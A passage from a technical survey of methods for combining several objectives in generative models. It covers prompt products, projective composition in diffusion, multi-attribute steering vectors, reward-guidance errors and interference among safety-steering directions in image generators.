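| School mathematics | 73.6 → 78.1 | 84.8 → 77.2 | 15.4 → 33.1 |
| Multiple-choice knowledge | 58.3 → 54.5 | 73.3 → 72.8 | 77.2 → 75.3 |

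The product beat the better prompt in eight of the fifteen cases. The gains came mainly on problems where both prompts had moderate success. If one prompt already solves a problem, the other adds little, and if both fail, agreement between them doesn't help. A stricter rule, which scores each response by the lower of the two prompts' probabilities for it, did slightly better than the product in all nine cases in the first three rows.

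Averaging whole-response probabilities can't beat the better prompt, because the mixture's accuracy is the average of its components' accuracies. Qwen sorted words correctly 13.6% of the time with one prompt and 4.5% with the other, and the mixture scored 9.6%, close to the expected 9.1%. Multiplying the probabilities can beat the better prompt, because the right answer can be likely under both prompts even when their mistakes differ.

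These comparisons show whether combining prompts helps, but not whether the response-level product is better than the token-level one. The direct evidence on that is mixed. For Phi on word sorting, the token-level product scored 26.2% and the response-level approximation scored 28.5%. The March 2026 version of the paper compares the best token-level rule with the best response-level rule. For Llama on word sorting, the token-level rule scored 45.0% and the response-level rule scored 42.3%. The margins of error overlap in both cases.

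With only one partial sample, sequential Monte Carlo is the same as token-level decoding, and adding more brings it closer to the response-level product. Accuracy for the product tended to rise with the first few partial samples and was stable beyond ten. The estimated closeness to the target levelled off at about 10 to 25 partial samples.

The March version also reports how strongly accuracy correlated with this closeness on individual problems. For the product, the average rank correlation was positive in all nine combinations of task and model, but ranged from only 0.03 to 0.31. For averaging, it was close to zero, as expected, because a better approximation only brings a mixture's accuracy closer to the average of its components. Correcting the token-level error therefore seems to help products, but only modestly on these tasks.

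The tasks may not be demanding enough to show the full effect. The same answer is correct under both prompts, so their outputs are less likely to diverge late in a response than those of a helpfulness model and a safety model. Chan and colleagues did not test open-ended writing or dialogue, where responses that satisfy one objective can differ greatly from those that satisfy another.

Loula and colleagues found a clearer benefit when they combined a single language model with constraints and checks on its output. Their tasks were writing data-science code, writing database queries, inferring goals and designing molecules. Weighting partial samples by the sums S<sub>t</sub> was one of three changes that improved accuracy. They estimated the KL divergence between each method's outputs and the response-level target, and the most accurate methods had the lowest divergence.

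## When terms can be added without interfering

Adding the correction terms leaves out log ρ, which measures how the objectives' factors vary together across the ways of finishing a partial sample. If each objective concerns its own independent part of the output, ρ equals 1 and the sum is exact. Bradley and colleagues worked out this case for diffusion models. Research on steering language models through their internal activations relies on a looser version of the same idea.

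### Taking one aspect from each model

Suppose a developer has one model trained only on photographs of a particular dog and another trained on oil paintings of other subjects, and wants oil paintings of that dog. Such pictures are unlikely under both models, because neither training set contains any.

Bradley and colleagues define success in such cases as *projective composition*. For each source distribution p<sub>i</sub>, the developer chooses a function Π<sub>i</sub> that extracts the aspect to take from it, such as the subject or the style. A combined distribution p̂ is a projective composition if, for every i,

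$$\Pi_i(x) \text{ has the same distribution for } x \sim \hat p \text{ as for } x \sim p_i$$

In the example, the combined pictures must have the same distribution of subjects as the dog model's pictures and the same distribution of styles as the painting model's. Many distributions may meet this definition, or none may.

A plain product can't meet it when the wanted output is outside every model's range, because the product is zero wherever any one model's probability is zero. In a small example, an image has n positions, each with brightness 1 if it holds an object and 0 if it is empty. The model for position i produces images with a 1 there and 0 everywhere else, plus a little Gaussian noise so that no probability is exactly zero. The developer wants an object at every position. The table gives the brightness of each position in the most likely image.

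| Rule | Two positions | Nine positions |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply the models | 1/2 | 1/9 |
| Also divide by the average of all the models, n − 1 times | 1/2 | 1/9 |
| Also divide by a model of empty images, n − 1 times | 1 | 1 |

Dividing by the average of the models gives the rule for conditioning on several attributes, with all the training images as the base. This produces the same faint compromise as the plain product. Dividing by the empty background instead leaves only what each model adds to an empty image, and together these additions produce a full object at each position.

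### Each term changes its own coordinates

The last rule works because each model differs from the background at a different position. Bradley and colleagues call the general condition *factorised conditionals*. Divide the coordinates of x, such as its pixel values, into separate sets M<sub>b</sub>, M<sub>1</sub>, …, M<sub>k</sub>, and write x<sub>M</sub> for the part of x in set M. The condition is that

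$$p_i(x) = p_i(x_{M_i})\;p_b(x_{\text{outside } M_i})$$

$$p_b(x) = p_b(x_{M_b})\;p_b(x_{M_1}) \cdots p_b(x_{M_k})$$

where p<sub>b</sub> is the shared background. By the first equation, a sample from p<sub>i</sub> is a background sample with only the coordinates in M<sub>i</sub> redrawn. By the second, the sets are independent of one another in the background.

When the developer divides p<sub>i</sub> by p<sub>b</sub>, everything outside M<sub>i</sub> cancels, so

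$$p_b(x)\,\frac{p_1(x)}{p_b(x)} \cdots \frac{p_k(x)}{p_b(x)} = p_b(x_{M_b})\;p_1(x_{M_1}) \cdots p_k(x_{M_k})$$

The right-hand side takes each set of coordinates from its own source, so it is a projective composition. The developer can use the left-hand side without knowing what the sets are.

Ordinary diffusion sampling is also exact here. Diffusion adds noise to each coordinate independently, so the noised distributions satisfy the same condition with the same sets. Combining the models and then adding noise gives the same result as adding noise and then combining them, so the summed scores are correct at every noise level. The covariance identity leads to the same conclusion. The factor F = p<sub>1</sub>/p<sub>b</sub> depends only on M<sub>1</sub> and G = p<sub>2</sub>/p<sub>b</sub> only on M<sub>2</sub>, and the two sets remain independent given the noisy image, so the average of FG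 is the product of the averages and ρ is 1.

This removes interference between objectives, but not the error from turning up the weight on a single one.

Checking whether the correction terms are at right angles is simpler than checking the condition, but Bradley and colleagues point out that right angles are the weaker property, since they don't guarantee that the sets are independent in the background. Factorised conditionals always pass the simpler test, because their terms are nonzero on different coordinates.

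### Placing objects and mixing colours

In the second of the three experiments in this table, Bradley and colleagues tried and failed to place several objects with the conditioning rule. Each experiment combined up to nine locations.

| Images for each location | Background | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One object, at that location | Empty scene | Works for several objects, then gets worse |
| One object, at that location | One object at a random location | Fails, often with no objects at all |
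| An object there and 0–4 elsewhere | 1–5 objects at random locations | Can exceed five objects, with flaws at high numbers |

The first two rows differ only in the background. When the background is an empty scene, the location models nearly satisfy the condition, because each changes only the pixels around its own location. They don't satisfy it exactly, because objects can overlap and cast shadows on one another, and these effects matter more as the scene fills up.

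The cluttered images come close to meeting the condition in a different way. If each location model's images already contain several random objects, the full training set looks much like a background in which each position is filled independently. In a simplified version with n positions, each filled with probability q, the mean squared relative difference between the two distributions is (1 − q)/(nq). For q = 0.3, this falls from 0.26 with nine positions to 0.02 with 100.

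A test with coloured objects shows that the separate coordinates can be colour channels rather than places in the image. Yellow objects combined successfully with blue, cyan and magenta ones, but not with red, green, brown or grey ones. A yellow object differs from the grey background of these scenes mainly in the blue channel. Blue, cyan and magenta objects roughly match the background in that channel and differ from it in the others, so their terms change different pixel values from yellow's. Red objects combined successfully only with cyan ones. In a simpler experiment with coloured squares, adding the terms for red and yellow produced a single yellow square, because yellow also uses the red channel.

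### When the learned scores lack the structure

The guarantee assumes exact scores, and a trained network may not learn the structure in its data. In *Local Mechanisms of Compositional Generalization in Conditional Diffusion*, Bradley (2025) trained single models on scenes with one to three objects and tested whether they could generate scenes with more. Each model received all the object locations as input, so there were no separate terms to add. A model that received the locations as a grid could place up to seven objects, while one that received them as a list could place only three. Bradley proves that a conditional distribution has the compositional structure exactly when the score at each pixel depends only on the relevant pixels and the relevant condition. Building this restriction into the list model raised its limit from three objects to nine.

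In *Catastrophic Compositional Generation*, Soiffer, Squires and colleagues (2026) separated errors in the scores from errors in the sampling. In one test, the background was a two-dimensional bell curve with variance 1 in each direction. One source had variance 10 in the first direction and the other had variance 10 in the second, so the target had variance 10 in both. The sources are factorised conditionals, and summing their exact scores worked. But a typical target sample is far from zero in both directions, which is rare in all the training data. The table gives the distance between the samples and the target, where lower is better.

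| Where the target lies | Exact scores | Scores learned from 10,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Within the training range | 0.035 | 0.075 |
| Outside it | 0.11 | 0.39 |

The target outside the range is about three times as wide, which explains the larger distance with exact scores but only part of the increase with learned scores. A method for correcting sampling errors made the results with learned scores much worse, with distances of up to 2.8, because there was no sampling error to correct and the method amplified the errors in the scores.

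The same two problems appeared in images of rooms. A couch and a wall painting occupy different parts of the picture, while a couch and a coffee table both need floor space. With summed scores, the sampler usually produced the couch and painting together if rooms with both were common in training, and less often if they were rare. The couch and table frequently failed to appear together even when the pair was common in training, and never appeared together when it was rare. These are illustrative samples rather than counts, but they suggest that adding scores requires both separable objectives and a base model that already produces outputs satisfying them together.

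### Independence in a hidden feature space

An oil-painting style affects every pixel, so style and subject can't be separated by pixel. They might still be separate in some other description of the image, with some features for style and others for subject. Bradley and colleagues prove that the combination rule gives the right distribution of finished images if some smooth, invertible change of coordinates turns the sources into factorised conditionals. Nobody has to find those coordinates, because changing coordinates multiplies every probability density by the same local stretching factor. The rule multiplies k source densities and divides by the background density k − 1 times, which leaves one such factor, as a density should have. A plain product of the sources leaves k factors, so its result depends on the coordinates.

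The proof doesn't extend to sampling, because the diffusion process adds its noise to pixels. Noise that is independent from pixel to pixel usually isn't independent from feature to feature, so features that are separate in the clean image become mixed in the noisy one. Summed scores are then correct only at the end of sampling, when the noise is gone. The proof extends to the earlier steps only if the change of coordinates is a rotation or reflection, which keeps independent Gaussian noise independent.

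In the colour test, for example, a linear change of coordinates can separate yellow from red, so the rule gives the right distribution for that pair too, yet both the ordinary sampler and more elaborate ones failed to reach it. One possible reason is that the combined distribution can change abruptly between two noise levels even when each source changes smoothly, which leaves a sampler no gradual path. But the size of the error depends on the amount of overlap. In a four-dimensional example, the ordinary sampler nearly missed two clusters of outputs when overlap was strong, but produced them only slightly too rarely when it was mild.

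Real image models probably have mild overlap in some cases and strong overlap in others. Bradley measured how 24 concepts, including animals, art styles and foods, changed the internal features of SDXL, a widely used text-to-image model. He compared these changes using cosine similarity, which is 1 for changes in the same direction, 0 for changes at right angles and −1 for changes in opposite directions. A similarity of 0 is necessary for exact separation but not sufficient. Pairs from the same category averaged 0.41 to 0.47, and pairs from different categories averaged 0.27 to 0.33. A style and an animal therefore overlap less than two animals do, but they still overlap. This fits an experiment by Bradley and colleagues, in which SDXL successfully combined a dog with a red hat but gave odd results for a dog with a horse, because both prompts control the subject.

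### Adding steering vectors

For language models, researchers have looked for separable behaviours in the *activations*, the long lists of numbers that each layer computes for every token. To make a *steering vector*, they average the activations over texts that show a behaviour, such as concise answers, and subtract the average over texts that don't. During generation, they add a multiple of this vector to the activation h at a chosen layer. With two behaviours at the same layer, this becomes

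$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha_1 v_1 + \alpha_2 v_2$$

where α<sub>1</sub> and α<sub>2</sub> are the strengths. This looks like adding correction terms, but there is no target distribution. The vectors affect the next-token probabilities indirectly, through all the later layers, and nobody has defined what those probabilities should be. Success means only that each behaviour appears and the text still makes sense, so it isn't evidence that summed terms reach the product distribution.

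The simplest form of interference depends on the angle between the vectors. In *ORBIT*, Ghasemi, Ziashahabi and colleagues (2026) found a cosine similarity of 0.46 between the vectors for casual and empathetic tones in a model with 3 billion parameters, and −0.45 between those for concise and expert tones. If each vector has length 1 and is added at strength 1, adding the casual and empathetic vectors moves the activation 1.46 units in each of their directions, while adding the concise and expert vectors moves it only 0.55 units in each of theirs. The vectors for a set of personality traits also differed in length by a factor of up to 2.8, so without rescaling the longest would dominate the sum.

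In *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs*, Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) tried to make a model less sycophantic and warmer at the same time, as one might want in a therapy chatbot.

| Steering | Sycophancy | Warmth |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.0 | 61.5 |
| Less sycophancy | 46.0 | 26.5 |
| More warmth | 84.5 | 66.0 |
| Both, plain addition | 51.5 | 30.0 |
| Both, orthogonalised | 51.5 | 42.0 |

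Adding the warmth vector raised warmth by 4.5 points on its own and by 3.5 points in the combination, so the two effects nearly add up. But the sycophancy vector removes a lot of warmth. To reduce this loss, Ogasawara and colleagues convert the activation to coordinates in which each steering vector is an axis, change those coordinates, and convert back. Changing one coordinate still adds a multiple of the same steering vector, so the improvement must come from adding different amounts. Warmth remained well below its unsteered level, which they attribute partly to a real link between the two traits.

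### Language and conciseness

Layer and strength matter as well as angle. Kang, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering*, steered four models with 8 to 70 billion parameters to answer English questions briefly and in another language. They tried each steering vector at four layers and five strengths. Steering the language worked best at the earliest layer tried and almost never worked at the latest, whatever the strength. Steering for conciseness generally worked best at a middle layer. In the 8-billion-parameter model, they therefore added the language vector at layer 6 and the conciseness vector at layer 14.

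With these settings, addition could produce both behaviours, but results varied widely between languages. Average results were generally worse than those from asking the model for a short answer in that language. The score combined the share of answers in the right language, the reduction in length and the relevance, so a failure on any of them lowered it sharply. Even one of the successes was a poor answer. Asked in English how vaccines work and what herd immunity is, the steered model didn't mention herd immunity and replied in ungrammatical German that translates as "Vaccines protect against infections: – No infection: No illness, no pain."

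The two vectors were nearly at right angles at most layers, with a slight positive similarity at late ones. This similarity was larger for languages that need more tokens to write the same text, so it may partly reflect token count. Kang and colleagues suggest that the vectors may need to be at right angles for addition to work, because adding them tended to do more damage when their similarity was further from zero. They call this evidence preliminary, and the pattern had exceptions.

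### Gates and targeted interventions

A constant strength pushes every token equally, even if the text already shows the behaviour. A *gate* computes the strength from the current activation. In *Compositional Activation Steering Across Languages and Behaviors with Contextual Gates*, Gurgurov, Maurya and colleagues (2026) kept the steering vectors fixed and trained a small gate for each behaviour at every layer. They tested 126 language-behaviour pairs on nine models. Scores run from 0 to 100 and again combine success at each behaviour with relevance.

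| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Constant strengths | 49.6 |
| Gates trained separately | 64.8 |
| Instructions in the prompt | 72.4 |
| Gates trained together | 82.5 |

The constant-strength method applied the same strength at every layer, which may put it at a disadvantage compared with choosing a layer for each vector. This can't explain the gap between separate and joint training, because both use the same vectors and the same kind of gate. Each vector changes the activations that later layers receive, including the inputs to the other behaviour's gate, and a gate trained alone isn't trained on those altered activations. In one model, joint training often made the gates push with opposite signs and raised the average product of their strengths from 0.08 to 0.46. The vectors stayed nearly at right angles throughout, so vectors can interact even when they are nearly perpendicular.

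Joint training also preserved more of the models' general knowledge. On four standard tests, two models averaged 70.7% without steering, 63.9% with jointly trained gates and 41.6% with constant strengths. But joint training loses much of the convenience of addition, because each new combination needs its own training examples and gates.

Gates without joint training are less reliable. ORBIT, by Ghasemi and colleagues, needs no training. It rotates the activation towards the behaviours that are currently lacking and leaves the token unchanged if none is lacking. Ghasemi and colleagues report consistent gains over constant strengths. But in tests by Gurgurov and colleagues, ORBIT averaged only 48.2, though it did better than constant strengths when the target language was English.

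Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Attribute Steering of Language Models via Targeted Intervention*, trained steering vectors and gates together, with penalties for unnecessary interventions and overlapping vectors. One of their examples is the question "How has immigration harmed the job market?" A model steered only to be helpful may accept the premise, while one steered only to avoid bias may refuse to answer. Their gates can act on "harmed" and ignore words such as "the". On toxic text, the toxicity gate averaged 0.61 and the other gates averaged 0.14. On neutral text, the toxicity gate averaged 0.08.

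This method answered 61.9% of questions correctly on a test of truthfulness, compared with 49.9% for the unsteered model and 58.6% for the best competing intervention. Removing the penalty on overlapping vectors lowered accuracy by 2.2 points. Removing either of the two penalties on unnecessary intervention lowered it more, by 3.9 and 4.6 points, so in this test choosing where to intervene mattered more than reducing overlap between vectors. Gurgurov and colleagues had difficulty reproducing the method and often found that the second behaviour had little visible effect, though they don't conclude that the method fails in general.

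### Style, safety and helpfulness

None of these experiments measures ρ for safety, helpfulness and style, so the following is an inference from the conditions for exact addition. Style is the best candidate for a separate term because a model can often give the same advice formally or casually. Safety and helpfulness often depend on the same content. For example, in an answer about combining medicines, the sentence that gives the dose may be both the most useful and the most dangerous part.

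Even style is separable only if it varies independently of content in the base model. Suppose half the possible completions of a partial response are safe and have a safety factor of 4, while the rest have a factor of 1. Suppose also that half of all the completions are polite and have a style factor of 3, while the rest have a factor of 1. The average safety factor is 2.5 and the average style factor is 2, so adding the terms gives the partial response a value of 2.5 × 2 = 5.

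| How safety and politeness occur | Correct value | ρ |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 5 | 1 |
| Every safe ending is polite, every unsafe one curt | 6.5 | 1.3 |
| Every safe ending is curt, every unsafe one polite | 3.5 | 0.7 |

If a chatbot's refusals are all polite, its outputs show some of the correlation in the second row. Brevity is another doubtful case, because a short answer may leave out a warning.

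A reasonable compromise would be to estimate one joint term for safety and helpfulness, scoring both on the same completions, and to add style separately. Before relying on this, a developer could take several partial responses to the same prompt, have the base model finish each one many times, and score the completions. For each partial response, the developer would then divide the average product of the joint and style factors by the product of their averages. If this ratio is about the same for every partial response, the style term is safe to add. If it varies widely, style belongs in the joint term too.

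## Estimated corrections and opposing directions

Premise 3 requires the estimated correction terms to be accurate enough to add. The usual approximation replaces the average over all completions with one or a few predicted endpoints. It is inaccurate even for one reward, and becomes less accurate as more objectives are added.

### Scoring one predicted endpoint

The sampler predicts k finished outputs y<sub>1</sub>, …, y<sub>k</sub> from the partial sample, and then uses the gradient of

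$$\log\left(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \exp\big(\lambda\, r(y_i)\big)\right)$$

where λ is the strength of the reward r. With a single endpoint, the logarithm cancels the exponential and leaves λ·r(y<sub>1</sub>). The sampler then simply climbs the reward of one guess.

Dandapanthula and Boffi solved a case where both the correct result and the shortcut's result have exact formulas. In this case, the base model's outputs follow a bell curve, and the reward falls with the squared distance from a best point a. Because this reward is quadratic, scoring the average predicted output, as many image generators do, gives the same pull as scoring a random predicted output does on average.

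If a base model has mean 0 and variance 1, and the reward is −(x − a)² with strength 1, the target is a bell curve with mean 0.67a and variance 0.33. Using one predicted endpoint per step, with very small steps, produces samples with mean 1.08a and variance 0.14. This shortcut leaves less than half the target variance and moves the mean past a, where the reward is highest.

The variety disappears because the shortcut doesn't account for the remaining uncertainty about the endpoint. Let s be the variance of the possible endpoints given the partial sample. The correct pull in this example is the shortcut's pull divided by 1 + 2λs. At the start s is 1, so the shortcut's pull is three times as strong as it should be. It is twice as strong as it should be halfway through, and correct only at the end.

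The overshoot has a related cause. While much of the sample is still undecided, the average endpoint lies closer to the base model's centre than the point where the deterministic sampler is heading. The shortcut keeps pushing until the average endpoint reaches a, and by then the sampler is on course to land beyond a.

### Adding objectives makes the error larger

Dandapanthula and Boffi consider a single reward, but their formulas also apply to several identical rewards, because using two copies of a reward is the same as doubling its strength.

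| Identical rewards | Excess pull at the start | Correct mean | Shortcut's mean | Correct variance | Shortcut's variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 times | 0.67a | 1.08a | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| 2 | 5 times | 0.80a | 1.28a | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 7 times | 0.86a | 1.26a | 0.14 | 0.002 |

The shortcut's variance shrinks as exp(−2λ), faster than the correct rate of 1/(1 + 2λ). With two rewards, its samples have about a tenth of the correct variance.

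The shortcut can make the variance too small even when the rewards disagree. Suppose one reward is −(x − 2)² and the other is −(x + 2)². Their sum is −2x² − 8, which has the same shape as the sum of two identical rewards centred on 0. The correct variance is again 0.20 and the shortcut's is 0.02, although the two correction terms now point in opposite directions whenever the predicted endpoint is between −2 and 2.

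The error here is worse than with one objective because both rewards act on the same number. If each acted on its own independent coordinate, only one reward would affect each coordinate, and the error would be no worse.

A developer could easily miss this problem, because the single-endpoint estimate for the sum of two rewards is exactly the sum of their separate estimates. Comparing a jointly computed term with the sum of the separate ones would not reveal the error, since both are wrong by the same amount.

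### Damping the reward

Dandapanthula and Boffi propose weakening the reward while the endpoint is still uncertain. If t runs from 0 for pure noise to 1 for the finished output, and the base model's variance is σ², they replace λ with

$$\lambda_t = \frac{\lambda}{1 + 2\lambda s_t}, \qquad s_t = \frac{\sigma^2(1-t)^2}{(1-t)^2 + t^2\sigma^2}$$

For a bell curve with the same variance in every direction, this schedule reaches the target exactly, with one predicted endpoint and no extra computation.

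When several quadratic rewards act on the same coordinates, the λ in the denominator has to be their total strength. The next table shows what happens if a developer damps each of two identical rewards as though it were the only one.

| Method | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Target | 0.80a | 0.20 |
| Shortcut, no damping | 1.28a | 0.02 |
| Each reward damped by its own strength | 0.98a | 0.11 |
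| Both damped by their total strength | 0.80a | 0.20 |

Damping each reward by its own strength makes each correction exact for its own objective. The third row therefore also shows the result of adding two exact corrections, so the two sources of error can be measured separately. Adding the corrections reduces the variance from 0.20 to 0.11, and estimating them badly reduces it further to 0.02.

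Choosing a lower fixed weight doesn't correct both the mean and the variance. For one reward, a strength of about 0.55 would give the correct variance of 0.33, but a mean of 0.77a instead of 0.67a.

The benefit of predicting more endpoints grows slowly. Dandapanthula and Boffi prove that outputs using k endpoints differ from the single-endpoint result by at most a constant times the square root of log k. Doubling the limit for eight endpoints would take 4,096 endpoints.

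Real images don't follow a single bell curve, so in practice σ has to be tuned by hand. Dandapanthula and Boffi tried this on FLUX.1, a text-to-image model with 12 billion parameters. When they rewarded blueness in a picture of an artist by candlelight, ordinary guidance produced blue images without the artist or the candles, while damped guidance produced a very blue picture that kept both. These comparisons used only four images per condition.

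In a more quantitative test, the prompt asked for a diner with a neon sign reading "ECLIPSE DINER", and the reward came from a vision-language model's judgement of whether "ECLIPSE" was clearly readable. The model's average probability of answering "yes" over 20 images was 0.78 without guidance, 0.63 with one endpoint, 0.78 with eight and 0.83 with damping. Ordinary guidance thus seems to have lowered the score. Damping was clearly better than ordinary guidance, but the margins of error are too wide to show that it was better than no guidance.

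In *How to Guide Your Flow*, Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026) argue instead that a widely used version of the shortcut, which scores the average predicted output, is better understood as a greedy method for increasing reward than as an attempt to sample from the target. At each moment, it makes the small adjustment that would be best if no more guidance followed.

Their own method predicts the endpoint much more accurately, by running the unguided sampler to the end, but it is still greedy. In the one-reward example its variance would be about 0.002, while the target's is 0.33. Predicting a single endpoint better therefore doesn't bring the sampler closer to the target. Dandapanthula and Boffi show that no damping schedule can fix this method either, even for a single bell curve.

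Huang and colleagues found that turning guidance off partway restores much of the variety. In their example, stopping guidance after 30% of the process gave a variance close to the target's. Their method can produce a high-reward image with as few as three network evaluations.

### No choice between distant modes

The base model's outputs often form separate clusters, or *modes*, such as pictures with different layouts. The exact correction can pull a partial sample towards a distant mode if the rewards there are high enough. A predicted endpoint usually lies in the mode that the sample is already approaching, so its gradient contains almost no information about the other modes.

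Dandapanthula and Boffi give an extreme example. The base model has two equally likely modes, centred on a positive number and its negative, and every negative output incurs the same penalty. With the penalty and strength they used in a simulation, 99.3% of samples should be positive, but the shortcut gave 50.2%. In theory, it gives 50% for any finite number of endpoints, because the gradient of a constant penalty is zero almost everywhere.

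A reward that slopes towards the better mode gives the sampler a direction to follow. When a smooth bump near the positive mode replaced the penalty, the shortcut did favour that mode. But a slope doesn't always solve the problem. In another test, the base model's outputs filled alternate squares of a checkerboard and the reward was a smooth bump near the centre. The target's total variance was 0.46, but the shortcut gave 1.93 with one endpoint and 1.40 with eight, because samples remained in squares that should have become rare.

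So the shortcut can make outputs too similar within a mode while leaving too many of them in the wrong modes. Raising the weights makes outputs within a mode even more similar and may not reduce the number in the wrong modes. Best-of-N sampling can choose between modes because it compares finished outputs.

This matters more with several objectives, because the outputs that satisfy all of them may be in a mode that few partial samples are approaching. Each term then improves its own reward near the current samples, and none moves them toward the better outputs.

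### An error bound for several rewards

Yu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Conflict-Aware Additive Guidance for Flow Models under Compositional Rewards*, try to bound the total error when a developer adds several estimated terms. They study flow models, close relatives of diffusion models that turn noise into an output along a deterministic path. Their bound has the form

$$\text{error} \;\lesssim\; A \;+\; G(G-1)\,\mu^2 \int_0^1 \mathbb{E}\big[1 - \cos\phi_t\big]\,dt \;+\; C$$

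The error is the squared Wasserstein distance between the target and the actual outputs, and ≲ means "at most, up to a constant factor".

The quantity A comes from the pairing of noise and outputs. A flow model maps each starting noise to a particular output. Reweighting the outputs changes which noise should lead to which output, but the usual methods keep the old pairing. If the pairing hardly needs to change, A is small.

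The middle term of the bound depends on the angles between the corrections. G is the number of objectives, μ is the length of each correction, which Yu and colleagues assume is about the same for all, and cos φ<sub>t</sub> is the average cosine similarity between pairs of corrections at time t. For two corrections that have length 1 at all times, the middle term is 0 when they point the same way, 2 when they are at right angles and 4 when they point in opposite directions. For five such corrections at right angles to one another, it is 20.

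C is the error from scoring a single average endpoint. It grows with the number of objectives, the curvature of the exponentiated reward and the uncertainty about the endpoint. It shrinks near the end of generation, when the partial sample largely determines the output. It is also smaller where the predicted endpoint already has a high reward.

### Why right angles can still be harmless

The middle term of the bound seems to contradict the finding that separable objectives combine exactly. Such objectives produce terms at right angles, and the middle term is positive in that case.

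An upper bound only limits how large an error can be, so there is no contradiction. This bound is loose because Yu and colleagues assume, in a footnote, that the exact joint correction is as long as the sum of the separate terms would be if they all pointed the same way. For two terms of length 1, that sum would have length 2 and squared length 4. If the terms are at right angles, their sum has a squared length of 2, and the bound counts the difference of 2 as possible error. But for separable objectives, the exact joint correction is that shorter sum, so nothing is missing from it.

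The same assumption can also hide an error. Two identical rewards always produce terms that point the same way, so the middle term is 0, but adding their exact corrections gave a variance of 0.11 instead of 0.20. A valid bound has to account for that loss elsewhere, presumably in C. The opposed rewards centred on 2 and −2 lose exactly as much variance as the identical ones, so a developer can't determine from angles alone how far the outputs are from the target.

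Opposing directions can still be a useful warning. Yu and colleagues describe two rewards that each have two peaks, one of which they share. The best outputs are at the shared peak, but the gradients can cancel between the other two peaks, at a small peak in the summed reward. A sampler that reaches this small peak gets stuck there, although neither reward is high. The exact correction would take the distant shared peak into account, so this is another failure to choose between modes.

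### A learned correction where the terms disagree

The method of Yu and colleagues keeps the cheap sum when the terms agree and replaces it when they don't:

$$\text{guidance} = (1 - w)\cdot\text{summed terms} + w\cdot\text{learned term}$$

The software measures the disagreement between the terms as 1 minus their average cosine similarity, then maps it to a number between 0 and 1 to set w. The learned term is the gradient of a small network. To train the network, the software runs the guided sampler to the end from many partial samples and fits the network to the total reward of each finished output. Training uses only partial samples where the disagreement exceeds a threshold.

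They compared this with simple addition and with PCGrad, a method from multi-task training. When two gradients point against each other, PCGrad removes the opposing part of each. The table gives percentages, and higher is better.

| Test | Simple addition | PCGrad | Learned correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-dimensional data, classifiers want the same label | 89.0 | 89.2 | 88.7 |
| Two-dimensional data, classifiers want different labels | 71.7 | 75.2 | 93.8 |
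| Maze planning, two new obstacles | 16 | 27 | 79 |
| Robot stacking cubes, two new obstacles | 12 | 0 | 72 |
| Robot stacking cubes, obstacles and smooth movement | 9 | 0 | 61 |

The first two rows measure how well the samples stay within the range of realistic data, and the others measure success at the task. In the first row, where the terms mostly agree, the learned correction made no real difference. In the second, it improved the result by 22 points, and every sample also satisfied both classifiers. Since good outputs existed, the objectives did not conflict, even though the correction terms had opposing directions.

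In the last row, the learned correction also reduced the average number of violations per attempt from 1.8 to 0.4, and it took only about 10% longer to run than simple addition. The base model always succeeds without added requirements, so a 61% success rate is still a large drop. With six obstacles in the maze, the learned correction's success rate fell to 34%, compared with 12% for simple addition.

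When PCGrad was used to remove the opposition between the terms, success at stacking cubes fell to zero, which suggests that opposition isn't the whole problem. Deleting part of an inaccurate term doesn't supply the missing information about where the sample will end up.

The learned term supplies some of that information, but it isn't the exact correction. The network learns the average reward instead of the average *exponentiated* reward, so it can't capture whether the same completions do well on every objective. Its advantage probably comes mainly from training on outputs the sampler reached rather than on rough predictions. Success rates don't measure whether outputs occur in the proportions that the product distribution specifies.

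The method is also somewhat less convenient because it requires training a network before use. Training took about ten minutes in the maze tests, and a new set of objectives would need a new network.

### Safety directions that interfere

In *When Safety Collides*, Xiang, Hong and colleagues (2026) found interference within a single objective, safety. They studied Safe Latent Diffusion, a method that steers an image generator away from harmful content. At each step, the image network makes one prediction for the user's prompt and another for a list of harmful keywords, and the software pushes the image away from the second prediction. The keywords cover seven categories, including hate, violence and sexual content.

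They generated images with Stable Diffusion 1.5 from 500 prompts about sexual content and 500 about violence, and used automatic classifiers to detect harmful results. The table gives the percentage of harmful images.

| Categories steered against | Sexual prompts | Violence prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.2 | 52.8 |
| Hate | 72.4 | 34.6 |
| Sexual content | 3.2 | 26.4 |
| Violence | 59.4 | 6.2 |
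| Illegal activity | 64.6 | 18.6 |
| Hate and sexual content | 5.8 | 20.4 |
| All seven | 48.8 | 13.6 |

On sexual prompts, steering against the matching category nearly eliminated harmful images. Steering against all seven categories left almost half of the images harmful, and steering against hate alone produced more harmful images than no steering.

Violence prompts showed much less interference. Steering against all seven categories together reduced the rate from 52.8% to 13.6%, though steering against violence alone reduced it further. Steering against hate and sexual content together also worked better on these prompts than steering against either one, so combining categories doesn't always weaken the effect.

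Xiang and colleagues blame directions that diverge or partly cancel. They computed a separate direction for each category and found that some pointed against others, in a pattern that changed during generation. But the software merged the categories by putting all their keywords into one list, from which the network made a single prediction, so it never added the separate vectors. The text encoder may represent a long list poorly or give some words more influence than others, and either would weaken the sexual-content direction without vectors cancelling.

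The harmful rate depended heavily on the wording of the list. With all seven categories, the rate on sexual prompts was 48.8% for the standard 20 keywords, 42.9% for the seven category names alone and 25.8% for a list of 42 more specific terms. On a broader set of prompts, replacing the standard keywords with synonyms reduced the harmful rate from 25.2% to 14.8%.

The weakening is robust. The matching category alone worked better than the full list on both kinds of prompt with all three keyword lists, with the newer Stable Diffusion 3, and with SAFREE, a method that edits the representation of the prompt. The harmful effect of the hate direction is less certain. Adding that direction raised the rate by 5.2 points in the main test but by only 0.2 with the longer keyword list, and on Stable Diffusion 3 the rate was slightly lower with it (50.2%) than without it (51.0%).

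### Following one category at a time

As a remedy, Xiang and colleagues propose steering against only one category at a time. At each step, the software computes a direction for every category and measures its cosine similarity to the direction of the user's prompt. It then applies the safety correction for the category with the highest similarity.

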